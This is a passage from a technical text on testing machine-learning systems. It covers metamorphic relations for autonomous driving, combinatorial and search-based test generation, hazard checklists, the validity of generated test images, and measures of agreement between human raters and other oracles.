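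Baidu's description of this filter implies an irrelevance relation. A few extra points outside the region of interest, perhaps from an insect or sensor noise, must not stop the system from detecting an obstacle on the road. Zhou and Sun tested this with three different numbers of added points. For each number, they randomly chose 1,000 frames of lidar data that Baidu had recorded, scattered the points at random outside the region, and compared the obstacles detected before and after.

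| Random points added | Frames in which the software found fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even 1,000 extra points increased the data by less than 1 per cent. In one frame, adding just ten points stopped the system from detecting a pedestrian.

For simplicity, Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles. If a pedestrian vanished and a false obstacle appeared elsewhere, the count stayed the same and the frame passed, so the relation O ⊆ O′ may have failed more often than the table shows. But a violation doesn't always mean that the software missed a real obstacle, since the original result may have included a false one that the extra points removed. The test also left out Apollo's tracking program, which may make up for brief misses.

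Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Eight days later, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving vehicle. Zhou and Sun had no access to Uber's software, so their result does not explain that crash. The day after the crash, Baidu's Apollo team confirmed the error they had reported and suggested training the network on altered data.

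Lidar software remained sensitive to small changes in later tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) reports that random shifts of less than two centimetres changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5 per cent.

### How much a car should slow down

Traffic handbooks often tell drivers to slow down without specifying by how much, so the tester has to choose a figure. Deng and colleagues showed how much this choice affects the result. They pasted a pedestrian onto the roadside in 532 images and gave each original and altered image to networks that predict a speed. One network, based on ResNet101, did not predict a lower speed for the altered image in 12.8 per cent of the pairs. When the rule required a reduction of at least 10 per cent, the network failed in 88.9 per cent.

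In about three quarters of the pairs, the network slowed the car by less than 10 per cent. A drop from 50 to 49 km/h satisfies the weaker rule but may have nothing to do with the pedestrian. A network that ignored pedestrians and reacted at random to any edit would satisfy that rule about half the time. A more informative rule requires the car to slow down further when the pedestrian is moved closer. ResNet101 violated this rule in 22 per cent of cases.

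Deng and colleagues also asked experienced drivers to judge 345 pairs of images covering six rules. For four of the rules, the drivers typically found the predictions reasonable even when the program had reported a violation. The researchers still conclude that the violations were probably real errors. The samples for those four rules contained few violations, so the ratings are weak evidence either way.

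### From a traffic rule to a follow-up video

People had to write the rules for all of these tests. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, automated this step as well. Their system, AutoMT, uses language models to derive relations from local traffic rules and match them to recorded scenes:

1. Three language models read a traffic rule, and each writes a relation that names a type of road, a change to the scene and the expected response. The response must be to slow down, turn left, turn right or carry on as before. The models choose their terms from a list that two experts have reviewed.
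2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answers three yes-or-no questions about each version, such as whether it agrees with the rule. AutoMT stores the version with the fewest "no" answers in a database.
3. GPT-4o then looks at a recorded scene and describes the time of day, weather, road type and nearby objects. AutoMT adds the car's recorded speed and steering angle.
4. A search retrieves relations that resemble this description, and GPT-4o picks the best match, with a preference for those it has used least.
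5. An image editor adds an object or changes the weather, and a video generator turns the edited image into a follow-up video of about one second.

AutoMT, for example, turned the rule that drivers must stop at a steady red light into the relation that a car approaching a junction should slow down if a red light appears. A program then compares a driving network's outputs for the original and follow-up videos. To pass a "slow down" test, the network's predicted speed must fall below a limit that depends on how much the tested networks' predictions vary.

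#### Valid relations and valid videos

The researchers used 38 traffic rules from Germany and 72 from California. Three experts in metamorphic testing rated how well the relations matched the rules, and 93 per cent of the ratings for Germany and 94 per cent for California were "agree" or "strongly agree". But a relation can match a rule and still sometimes be invalid. From a rule about speed limits, AutoMT derived the relation that a car should slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which is wrong if the car is already driving at 40 km/h. From the rule that green means go, it derived the relation that the car should keep its speed, which is wrong if the car is standing still. Liang and colleagues rely on the search in step 4 to avoid such scenes by taking the car's speed into account.

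They compared AutoMT with nine relations that people had written for earlier studies, using the same image editors and video generator for both.

| | Hand-written relations | AutoMT |
|---|---|---|
| Different changes to the scene | 9 | 46 |
| Valid follow-up videos, Germany | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| Valid follow-up videos, California | 38.8% | 47.9% |
| Logically consistent relations, Germany | 100% | 89.8% |
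| Logically consistent relations, California | 100% | 98.3% |
| Violations, range across six driving networks | 5–16% | 9–28% |

AutoMT offers more variety, but it is not clearly better at producing valid tests. More than half of its follow-up videos were invalid, mostly because the intended change did not appear properly in the picture. The hand-written relations had the same problem, so better image editors would help both. Language models also did much of the validity checking. GPT-4o, which had helped write the relations, checked whether the road type had stayed the same.

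AutoMT produced a higher violation rate than the hand-written relations for every network in both regions, by up to 14 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 20.55 per cent is also a difference in percentage points, but it compares AutoMT with a weaker method based on a language model. Wrong relations and bad videos also cause violations, so a higher rate does not by itself show that a method is better at finding faults.

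#### What drivers thought of the verdicts

Liang and colleagues therefore showed 118 valid pairs of videos to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the network's response was reasonable.

| | Drivers saw a problem | Drivers saw no problem |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMT reported a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| AutoMT reported no violation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

AutoMT and the drivers agreed in 66.2 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent if AutoMT had reported the same number of violations at random. The drivers saw no problem in about a third of the violations AutoMT reported, and AutoMT missed about two fifths of the cases in which the drivers did see one. The drivers' judgements are also an uncertain standard, because the drivers agreed with each other only moderately more than expected by chance.

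Two of the disagreements show how a relation can be too weak or too strict. When AutoMT added a red light, one network slowed down and passed the test, but the drivers expected it to stop. When AutoMT added snow, another network kept its speed and failed the test, but the drivers thought that speed was safe enough.

### Who finds the relations

People who know a system well can find relations that are hard to dispute, as Zhou and Sun did from Baidu's description of its filter. But this takes time and expertise, so researchers have tried asking language models to propose relations. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. In an early one, ChatGPT proposed relations for nine systems. Some were correct, including relations for systems that nobody had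 tested this way before, but many were vague, unjustified or wrong. In a larger study of 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found some valid relations that human testers had overlooked, but also proposed plausible ones that were wrong.

Models seem to do better when experts restrict and correct them. In one study of a program for nuclear-style thermal and hydraulic safety calculations, a model checked its own proposed relations and revised them after expert feedback. It found all 44 relations the experts had identified and 24 more. For the driving simulator CARLA, another group gave a model fixed patterns for relations and had experts review its proposals, which reduced the number of invalid ones.

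AutoMT's fixed list of terms appears to have helped in a similar way. When GPT-4o wrote relations without traffic rules or the list, 36 per cent of the German follow-up videos and 32 per cent of the Californian ones were valid. With the rules but not the list, the figures fell to 32 and 20 per cent. The model tended to write detailed instructions that the image editor could not carry out.

Zheng and colleagues warn that if language models generate metamorphic relations, experts may spend their time checking relations instead of finding them. A model can generate a hundred relations in minutes, but an expert still has to notice that the one about the speed limit sign is wrong for a car driving at 40 km/h.

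### What a violation can mean

Suppose a tester adds a pedestrian to the roadside and the car does not slow down. The program reports a violation, which has several possible explanations.

| Explanation | Example | How a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault | The network does not react to the pedestrian | Repeat the test with other pedestrians and positions |
| Wrong relation | The car was already driving at walking pace | Ask drivers what they would do, and restrict the relation to higher speeds |
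| Unrealistic follow-up input | The editor drew a blur that nobody would recognise as a person | Inspect the picture, or have another program check the edit |
| Random variation | The system chooses different speeds for the same scene | Run the original scene several times |
| Simulator fault | The simulator shows the pedestrian in the wrong place | Test the simulator separately |

Image editors make unrequested changes to road scenes as well as to faces. When AutoMT added a group of pedestrians to one scene, the image editor also removed some trees. Liang and colleagues considered the trees unimportant, but removing a parked van could give the car a good reason to speed up. A tester could check for such effects by making an edit of similar size that should not matter, such as adding a bush well away from the road. If the car's speed changes as much as it did with the pedestrians, they are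 probably not the cause.

An invalid test can still reveal a real weakness. In a simulated test of drone software, researchers rotated all the objects around the drone and expected it to behave as before. They forgot to rotate the sun, so a shadow fell on the landing pad and the drone had trouble landing. The two scenes were not equivalent, but a drone should be able to land in a shadow. The researchers gave it a sensor less sensitive to light.

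Simulators can also have faults. *Validating autonomous driving*, a thesis on metamorphic testing, applied the method to simulators and found bugs in CARLA and in a simulator from the car maker NIO. Without such a check, a tester might blame the vehicle's software for errors caused by the simulator.

Metamorphic relations can also help separate real failures from false alarms. Han and Zhou (2020), in *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Apollo in simulated scenes where obstacles suddenly appeared and disappeared. A collision in such a scene may be unavoidable, so it does not prove that the software is at fault. They used metamorphic relations to filter the results and recorded a genuine failure rate of 3.7 per cent. The Apollo team confirmed some of the failures. One possible relation is that a car that avoids an obstacle should also avoid the same obstacle when it appears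 further away. If the car hits only the more distant obstacle, short notice cannot explain the collision.

Crashes provide an objective check on a metamorphic relation. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used recordings from a driving simulator, including 196 crash cases. They altered the background, added snow or narrowed the lane, and required the network's output to stay within a tolerance. The snow relation performed best, raising an alarm in 141 of the crash cases and in 72 of 480 cases without a crash, so about a third of its alarms were false.

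Crashes made up 29 per cent of these cases, a far higher share than in ordinary driving. If only one case in 1,000 led to a crash, the same relation would give about 200 false alarms for every correct one. Some of those false alarms might still be worth investigating, because a network that steers differently in snow can have a real fault without causing a crash.

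## Deriving test cases from a one-sentence requirement

A metamorphic relation lets a tester judge outputs without knowing the right answers, but the tester still has to choose the inputs. The requirement "Identify the person in the picture" does not mention glasses, dusty lenses or ten-year-old photographs. A tester has to think of such conditions, decide which ones matter, and find or make pictures that show them.

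### From one sentence to 1,920 cases

Zhu and colleagues describe how to derive test cases for an automatic passport gate. The tester first lists the *operating conditions*, meaning whatever can vary when people use the gate. Travellers differ in age, sex and ethnic background. Some wear glasses or make-up or have dyed their hair. The passport photograph may be many years old, the lens may be dusty, and the camera may point at the face from an unusual angle.

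The tester then divides the conditions into normal and abnormal. In normal conditions, a traveller wears no glasses or make-up and has a recent passport photograph. The tester collects real photographs of people of various ages, sexes and backgrounds in these conditions and uses them as seeds. To produce the abnormal conditions, the tester edits the seeds, for example by drawing glasses on a face. If nobody can make a convincing edit for a condition, Zhu and colleagues move it to the normal group, and the tester has to collect photographs that show it.

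They give no numbers, but an example shows how fast the test suite grows. Six ethnic backgrounds, five age groups and two sexes make 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 seed groups. Each of five abnormal conditions (glasses, make-up, dyed hair, an old passport photograph and a dusty lens) can be present or absent, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The full suite has 60 × 32 = 1,920 cases.

Each case is a kind of comparison, so a tester cannot establish its error rate from a single comparison. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 300 people without an error to show that the gate wrongly rejects fewer than 1 per cent of travellers in one case. Doing this for every case would take 576,000 comparisons, and testing impostors would require more cases.

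Another tester could derive a different test suite from the same sentence. Zhu and colleagues consider added glasses inapplicable to passport control, yet they list glasses among the gate's abnormal conditions. It makes sense to test glasses because some travellers will forget to take them off. But the tester then has to decide whether the gate should recognise a traveller in glasses or ask the traveller to remove them. If the gate should ask, a relation that requires the same answer with and without glasses is the wrong check.

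Editing a recent photograph can only approximate what somebody looked like ten years ago, so a tester who does not trust the result has to collect real photographs taken years apart. This doubles the seed groups to 120 and halves the combinations per group to 16. The total is still 1,920, but the tester has to find suitable people for twice as many groups.

### What a smaller suite misses

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of cases by covering every pair of settings instead of every combination. For glasses and make-up, the suite needs a case with both, one with neither, one with only glasses, and one with only make-up. The smallest suite that does this for every pair of the five conditions has six cases.

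| Case | Glasses | Make-up | Dyed hair | Old photograph | Dusty lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With 60 seed groups, this makes 360 cases instead of 1,920. The method assumes that most failures need only a few interacting factors, according to *TestifAI* (2026), which applies it to altered images.

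The smaller suite misses a fault that appears only when a traveller has glasses, make-up and an old photograph, because no case contains all three. The six cases cover 55 of the 80 possible settings of three conditions. No case contains just one abnormal condition, so if the gate rejects the traveller in case 2, the tester cannot tell whether the glasses, the photograph or the dust caused the rejection. Adding a case for each condition alone would help and bring the suite to 660.

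A tester could cut many more cases by treating background, age and sex as three further conditions and covering only pairs among all eight. The minimum would then be 30 cases, one for each pairing of background and age group. This would be risky for face recognition. One of the highest false match rates NIST reported was for Nigerian women over 65, and a suite built on pairs might not include that combination of three characteristics.

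Zhu and colleagues define pair coverage more loosely, requiring each pair of edits to appear together in some test case but not each edit to appear without the other. If the order of the edits does not matter, one picture with all five edits satisfies this definition. Adding the unedited seed makes two cases per group, or 120 in all. A gate could pass both cases and still fail whenever a traveller wore glasses without make-up.

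Some combinations are impossible, such as a four-year-old with a passport photograph taken nine years ago. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools that generate combinatorial suites and describes how constraints exclude invalid cases. People have to write the constraints, and a mistaken one would remove cases that can happen, without warning.

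### A turn across oncoming traffic

A test case for a vehicle is a scene that develops over time and depends partly on what the vehicle does. The tester starts from the operational design domain, which might be city streets with a 50 km/h limit, by day and night, in dry weather and rain but not snow. Even within this domain, "drive safely" covers hundreds of manoeuvres, so the tester picks one, such as turning across oncoming traffic into a side road.

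A *scenario* describes such a situation but leaves some quantities, called parameters, open. The tester decides what range to give each parameter.

| Parameter | Possible range | Decision behind the range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the oncoming car | 20–70 km/h | How far other drivers may exceed the limit |
| Its distance when the turn could begin | 20–150 m | How far ahead the vehicle needs to see |
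| Rain | None to heavy | How much rain is still inside the domain |
| Light | Midday to night | Whether to include low sun in the camera |
| Pedestrian entering the side road | Never, or 0–6 seconds into the turn | Whether people cross away from marked crossings |

The first decision has a large effect. Suppose the vehicle needs four seconds to clear the oncoming lane, and a good turn must leave another second before the other car arrives. The other car must then be at least 69 metres away if it is travelling at 50 km/h, and 97 metres away at 70 km/h. A tester who ends the range at the speed limit will not find out whether the vehicle turns in front of a car that is 80 metres away and speeding at 70 km/h.

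Ten values for each of the five parameters give 100,000 cases. If each takes 30 seconds to simulate, one computer needs about 35 days. Most of the cases reveal little. For example, a car 150 metres away at 20 km/h takes 27 seconds to arrive.

One way to avoid running them all is to sample at random. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for describing which scenes can occur and how often. A program then draws scenes independently and calculates a confidence interval for the chance of a safe response. The researchers tested Qwen-VL, a general vision-language model, on right turns in rain and found that its responses had at least a 90 per cent chance of being incorrect or unsafe. This figure applies to the mix of scenes they described, which may differ from the mix on real roads.

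### How a search chooses the next case

Random sampling takes no account of earlier results, whereas *search-based testing* uses them to choose the next case. It needs a score, often called fitness, that shows how close each case came to a failure. For the turn, the score could be the number of seconds between the vehicle leaving the oncoming lane and the other car arriving. A common kind of search, the genetic algorithm, imitates breeding:

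1. A program generates some scenes at random, runs them and calculates their scores.
2. It keeps the scenes that came closest to a failure.
3. It makes new scenes by taking some parameters from one of these and the rest from another (*crossover*), and by changing single values (*mutation*).
4. It runs the new scenes and repeats the process until the time runs out.

Suppose one scene has a car 90 metres away approaching at 60 km/h, which leaves 1.4 seconds to spare, and another has a car 80 metres away approaching at 50 km/h, which leaves 1.8 seconds. Crossover can combine the shorter distance with the higher speed, which leaves 0.8 seconds. If the vehicle still turns after mutation raises the speed to 70 km/h, that leaves only 0.1 seconds.

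A vehicle that never turned would get a perfect score, so the tester would need a second score for needless waiting. The search also does not widen the ranges, so if the tester left out low sun, breeding more test cases will not produce it.

#### ISU-Test

Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, report how much a search can gain over random testing. Their tool, ISU-Test, checks software that answers questions about pictures of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt and which way a child seat faces. The tool places people and objects in a three-dimensional model of the car and renders a picture, so the right answers are known from the placement. Constraints prevent impossible scenes, such as a suitcase and a child in the same place.

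The main score is the weighted share of correct answers. Eight answers, mostly about safety, count for 10 per cent each, and four others, such as the one about the driver's expression, count for 5 per cent each. A second score is higher for scenes that differ from earlier ones. The researchers tested three general models and two BMW prototypes, and compared ISU-Test with random scenes.

| System | At least one wrong answer: ISU-Test | Random | About a fifth of the score lost: ISU-Test | Random |
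|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| MoonDream2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |

The paper's headline figure, a failure rate up to ten times higher, is for Gemini and counts only the more serious failures. When any wrong answer counts, the search raised Gemini's failure rate by a factor of only 1.6. For MoonDream2, the search could find nothing that random testing missed, because the model failed on every scene.

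None of these percentages estimates how often the software would fail in real cars, because the search keeps returning to difficult scenes and the random scenes are not based on data about what people have in their cars. Many of the extra failures also resembled ones that random testing had found. When the researchers grouped the failures by similarity, both methods had found failures in nearly every group. The search had a clearer advantage when the models had to describe the scene in their own words. With GPT-5-Chat, it found failures in 83 per cent of the groups on that task, compared with 38 per cent for random testing.

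Sorokin and Friedl also rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car, with a doll as the baby. For 89 per cent of the answers, the lighter BMW prototype was either right about both the rendered and the real picture or wrong about both. This is encouraging, but the figure includes all the easy questions that the prototype answered correctly both times, so it does not show what share of the failures recurred in the real car. Results often differed between the two pictures for suitcases partly hidden behind the front seats and for dark belts on black shirts.

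### Using a hazard checklist

A search explores conditions that somebody has already listed. To extend the list, engineers in other industries use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that became established in chemical plants. They divide a system into parts, list each part's properties, and combine every property with guide words such as "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". Experts then ask what each combination could mean and what harm could follow.

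Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did this for computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They followed light from its source, through the air and off objects, to the lens, the electronics and the algorithm, and looked for anything that could cause information to be lost. They divided the system into seven parts with 52 properties in total, and combined each property with each of 17 guide words, which made 884 combinations. Some combinations produced several hazards and others none, so the first version of the list had 947 entries. The work took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger.

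For the passport gate, a tester who applies the guide word "more" to the intensity of a light source might think of sunlight overexposing a face. Applying "where else" to the position of an object might suggest a traveller in a wheelchair, whose face is below the usual height. The tester still has to think of these cases, and another tester using the same guide words might think of neither.

A checklist can also expose gaps in existing test data. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras. They then looked for these hazards in three well-known datasets. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained the most, with 76, or 26 per cent. Six stereo programs made up to 2.2 times as many errors in the areas marked as containing hazards as in the whole pictures, so the hazards were worth looking for. A follow-up paper, *Analyzing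 Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017), applied a revised checklist to five datasets and listed the test cases still missing.

The checklist later grew to 1,470 entries. Hu and colleagues used that version to choose image changes for their experiment on human vision. They kept 954 entries and dropped those about the algorithm, the number of cameras and the passage of time, because editing a single picture cannot represent them. This was reasonable for their purpose, but one guide word about time is "faster", as when an object moves faster than expected. A tester who reused the shorter list for the turn would lose the entry that prompts a test with a speeding car.

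Each of the eight image edits in their experiment represents a different entry, so they cover less than 1 per cent of the 954 entries. To cover the rest, a tester would have to find or write other edits, or collect photographs.

CV-HAZOP concerns the loss of visual information, so it is unlikely to prompt a tester to think of hazards in which no visual information is lost. For example, a passport portrait blended from two people can be sharp and well lit. Neither the lighting nor the lens was the problem when a remote worker told a Waymo vehicle that a school bus had no active signals. Zendel and colleagues do not consider the list final and invite additions.

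### When a generated picture is not a valid test

Once a tester has chosen the conditions, a program can generate pictures that show them, but a program that searches for failures may produce pictures nobody could label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. A picture of a car is invalid for software that identifies animals. An unrealistic picture, such as one of an oddly coloured dog, can still be valid if the animal is clearly a dog.

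They ran five generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs. Every generated picture had made a classifier give an unexpected answer. Two people then chose a label or "none of these" for each picture. In all, 220 people took part. The table gives the range across the generators.

| | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people agreed on whether the picture was valid | 93–99% | 68–76% | 50–100% |
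| Valid, among those pictures | 81–100% | 61–96% | 60–100% |
| Still showed the original label, among the valid ones | 54–99% | 9–79% | 83–100% |

The shares of valid pictures are on the high side because Riccio and Tonella excluded pictures on which the two people disagreed. A picture that only one person sees as a house number hardly has a confident label. Counting those pictures as invalid leaves 296 valid house numbers out of 500, or 59 per cent.

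A valid picture that no longer matches its label is harder to notice than an invalid picture. One generator turned house numbers into other readable house numbers, and only 9 per cent of its valid pictures kept the original digit. If a 5 becomes a clear 1 and the classifier outputs "1", the test reports a fault although the output is right.

Searching for failures makes this more likely. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used a genetic search to change the numbers from which a generator builds a picture. The search favoured pictures for which the classifier's confidence in the original label, minus its confidence in the strongest alternative, was low. Some of these pictures also looked less like the original class to people. *DILLEMA* (2025), which used a different generator, reports that people found that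 99.7 per cent of a random sample of 300 edited pictures kept their label. Among the pictures that the classifier got wrong, people accepted only 82.7 per cent as valid. A tester who checks a random sample of generated pictures may therefore greatly underestimate the share of false alarms among the reported failures.

#### What newer image generators changed

Maryam and colleagues compared older generators with a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise. With small changes, 99 per cent of its misclassified pizza pictures were valid, and 93 per cent of the valid ones still showed pizza. For teddy bears, 92 per cent were valid, but only about half of those still showed a teddy bear. On handwritten digits, the diffusion model produced a smaller share of valid pictures than the older generators, so a newer generator is not always better.

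Making generated pictures more typical can raise their validity but reduce their variety. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, moved the generator's internal numbers closer to their average. At one setting, people accepted 80 per cent of the digits, up from 44 per cent, but a measure of the differences between the pictures fell by about a fifth. Each percentage comes from only 25 pictures. The trade-off is awkward for testers, who often use a generator to get unusual pictures.

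Current editors are much better at adding weather to pictures. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, added fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 pictures taken from a car on clear days. The best AI editor's pictures passed as realistic about 3.6 times as often as those of the best conventional program, and darkness was the hardest condition. Three AI models judged the pictures, and no people checked their verdicts. The models also rejected some real photographs of bad weather.

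Image editors still make unrequested changes. Sorokin and Friedl tried two recent editors, NanoBanana and GPT-Image-1, to make their rendered car interiors more lifelike, but decided against them because they could move the driver's arms or change the camera angle. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), an editor built for driving scenes, also addresses existing editors' failure to preserve the original content.

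Checking the pictures may also take expertise. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes labellers who could spot blur and strange colours in edited photographs of power equipment, but could not tell whether a cracked insulator still had its crack.

### Whether the list is long enough

Neither code coverage nor neuron coverage shows whether a tester has thought of enough conditions. *Testing machine learning based systems* (Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2020) explains that a single input usually runs all of a learned component's code. Activating every neuron would not reveal that nobody had thought of twins or low sun.

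Comparing independent lists gives some idea of how many conditions are missing. Suppose one tester lists 40 conditions for the passport gate and another lists 30, with 24 on both lists. The second tester found 24 of the first tester's 40, or 60 per cent. If her 30 conditions are also 60 per cent of all the relevant ones, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. But two testers with the same training tend to overlook the same conditions, which makes the estimate too low.

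Records from real use are a better check. If inspectors review 10,000 randomly chosen passages through the gate and every one fits the list, the 3/n rule puts the share of passages in unlisted conditions below 0.03 per cent. At a gate with a million travellers a year, that still allows up to 300 passages a year in untested conditions. The inspectors also have to be able to recognise an unlisted condition, and records from summer alone may miss winter conditions such as hats.

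The percentage of conditions covered depends on which conditions are on the list. A tester who has run all 1,920 cases has covered 100 per cent of the combinations. If a colleague then adds headscarves as a sixth abnormal condition, there are 3,840 combinations, and the same tests cover 50 per cent.

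## Using people and other models to judge the result

Suppose a simulated car overtakes a cyclist, leaving a gap of 1.3 metres. The car breaks none of the tester's written rules and violates no metamorphic relation, but the tester doesn't know whether a good driver would have done the same. The tester can ask people, compare the car with another system built for the same task, or have an AI model judge the manoeuvre. Whichever method they use, they need a reason to trust the result.

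### What raters are asked

A judge's answer can depend on how the question is worded. Engineers who test automatic emergency braking have to classify each of the system's interventions as necessary or unnecessary. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) identifies three meanings of "necessary" in earlier work: the driver would have wanted the car to brake, the situation was dangerous, or the car would otherwise have crashed. If a child runs towards the road and stops at the kerb, braking may be necessary in the first two senses but not in the third.

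Betschinske and Peters ran a simple braking system on drone recordings of real traffic. Three people with a background in automotive engineering then reviewed its interventions. They answered one question about each of the three meanings and a fourth about whether the intervention was correct overall, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. All three gave the same answer to the overall question for 73 per cent of the 204 events analysed.

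Other researchers ask people how risky a situation feels. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), licensed drivers watched motorway events in six-second clips and rated the risk from 0 to 10 after each one, producing 141,628 ratings. The ratings can show when a manoeuvre starts to feel risky, but someone still has to choose which rating counts as a failure.

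### How far raters agree

A high percentage of identical answers can be misleading when one answer is very common. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected if they answered at random but used each answer as often as they actually did. If each rater calls 85 per cent of drives reasonable, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 per cent of drives by chance. Actual agreement of 90 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

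Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement corrected for chance, and it can handle several raters and ordered answers. Alpha was 0.70 for the overall question about braking, which Betschinske and Peters consider acceptable. They then showed the three raters the verdicts of a set of rules and asked whether they agreed with those verdicts. All three raters gave the same answer for 76 per cent of events, but alpha was only 0.12 because nearly every answer was "strongly agree".

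Raters tend to agree less as the question gets vaguer. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), kappa between human raters was 0.93 for whether a stop sign was present, 0.69 for how dense the traffic was and 0.33 for how good the visibility was at a junction. *DriveDNA* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a check of automatic labels against video. Of the labels for slowing before a bend, the checker accepted every one they had an opinion on, but they accepted only 84 per cent of the labels for keeping a large gap. Whether a drive was safe is a vague question, more like the one about visibility than the one about stop signs.

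The braking study also suggests that raters disagree most about the most important cases. Its rules class an intervention as necessary if the car would have hit something had it kept the same acceleration along its recorded path. All three raters strongly agreed with the verdict for 89 per cent of the 168 interventions classed as unnecessary, but for only 17 per cent of the 36 classed as necessary. In most of the disputed cases, a very slight change in acceleration or braking would have prevented the collision.

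Before the raters saw the rules' verdicts, their answers differed on average by 0.31 steps on the scale from the rules' verdicts and by 0.40 from each other. All three raters also missed an event in which the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped, although their instructions told them to report such overlaps. They saw only outlines from above, and a driver's view might have improved their agreement.

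Research teams handle disagreement between raters in different ways. *WorldLens* (2025) had two groups rate each computer-generated driving video and re-evaluated those on which the groups differed. *nuReasoning* (2026) removed cases that remained ambiguous after expert review. Removing these cases gives cleaner labels but also discards situations in which a vehicle may need good judgement. A tester could instead keep each case and record the vote, for example that six of ten drivers accepted an overtaking manoeuvre.

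### Watching a simulation

Many simulator tests fail a car only if it leaves its lane, so a car that runs a red light in the correct lane passes. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) compared the results of such tests with how 50 people rated the safety of simulated drives on a scale from 1 to 5.

People gave higher safety ratings to the drives that passed than to those that failed. When the car left its lane, they gave much lower ratings if there were also obstacles, a difference not reflected in the simulator's verdict. Obstacles made no significant difference to the ratings when the car stayed in its lane.

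The participants watched some drives on a screen and others through a virtual reality headset. Ratings were slightly lower with the headset, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants felt significantly safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard. Being in control may itself make people feel safer, but a participant who brakes also changes the drive, so the two sets of ratings are for different driving behaviour.

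No one in Birchler and colleagues' study rode in a real car, so it cannot show how ratings of a simulation differ from ratings on a road. The difference could be large, because a passenger in a real car feels hard braking that may look smooth on a screen, and can also be injured. A tester who wants to rely on simulated drives could have the same people rate a few manoeuvres both in the simulator and on a test track.

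### Comparing several systems

A pseudo-oracle, a second program written for the same task, needs neither labels nor raters. DeepXplore, a tool that Pei, Cao and colleagues presented in 2017, applied the idea to neural networks. It altered unlabelled images until several networks trained for the same task disagreed, using changes also designed to activate more of their neurons.

When two face recognisers disagree about whether two photographs show the same person, one of them is wrong, but two driving systems can choose different manoeuvres and both drive well.

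Agreement can also be misleading. To test a network that reads handwritten digits, Guerriero (2020) compared its answers with those of two other networks in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*. The majority answer counted as correct, or the tested network's own answer if all three differed. Over five runs of 20,000 images each, this method put the network's average accuracy at 98.6 per cent, when it was actually 96.0 per cent. In a typical run, the method therefore reported about 300 errors when there were about 800, and missed roughly 500 or more.

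The result would have been very different if the networks had made errors independently. Suppose each of the other two networks also misreads 4 per cent of images and is equally likely to choose any of the nine wrong digits. When the tested network makes an error, the chance that at least one of the others makes the same error is about 2 × 0.04/9, or 0.9 per cent. The comparison also misses the error if all three answers differ, which has a chance of about 6.9 per cent and usually means that one of the others is right and the other makes a different error. The comparison should then miss about 8 per cent of the errors, or just over 60 of the 800.

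Different models may make the same error because the input is unclear. Some digits are so badly written that any reader would misread them in the same way. Models may also share errors because they share training data. Guerriero notes that a fault in the training set may affect every version of a system, which makes it very hard to find by comparing versions. If the training labels mark wheelchair users as something to ignore, as the merged classes in *nuScenes* did, three detectors trained on them may all miss the same person. In face recognition, several products trained on few pictures of elderly West African women may confuse the same two women, and a majority vote would then confirm the false match.

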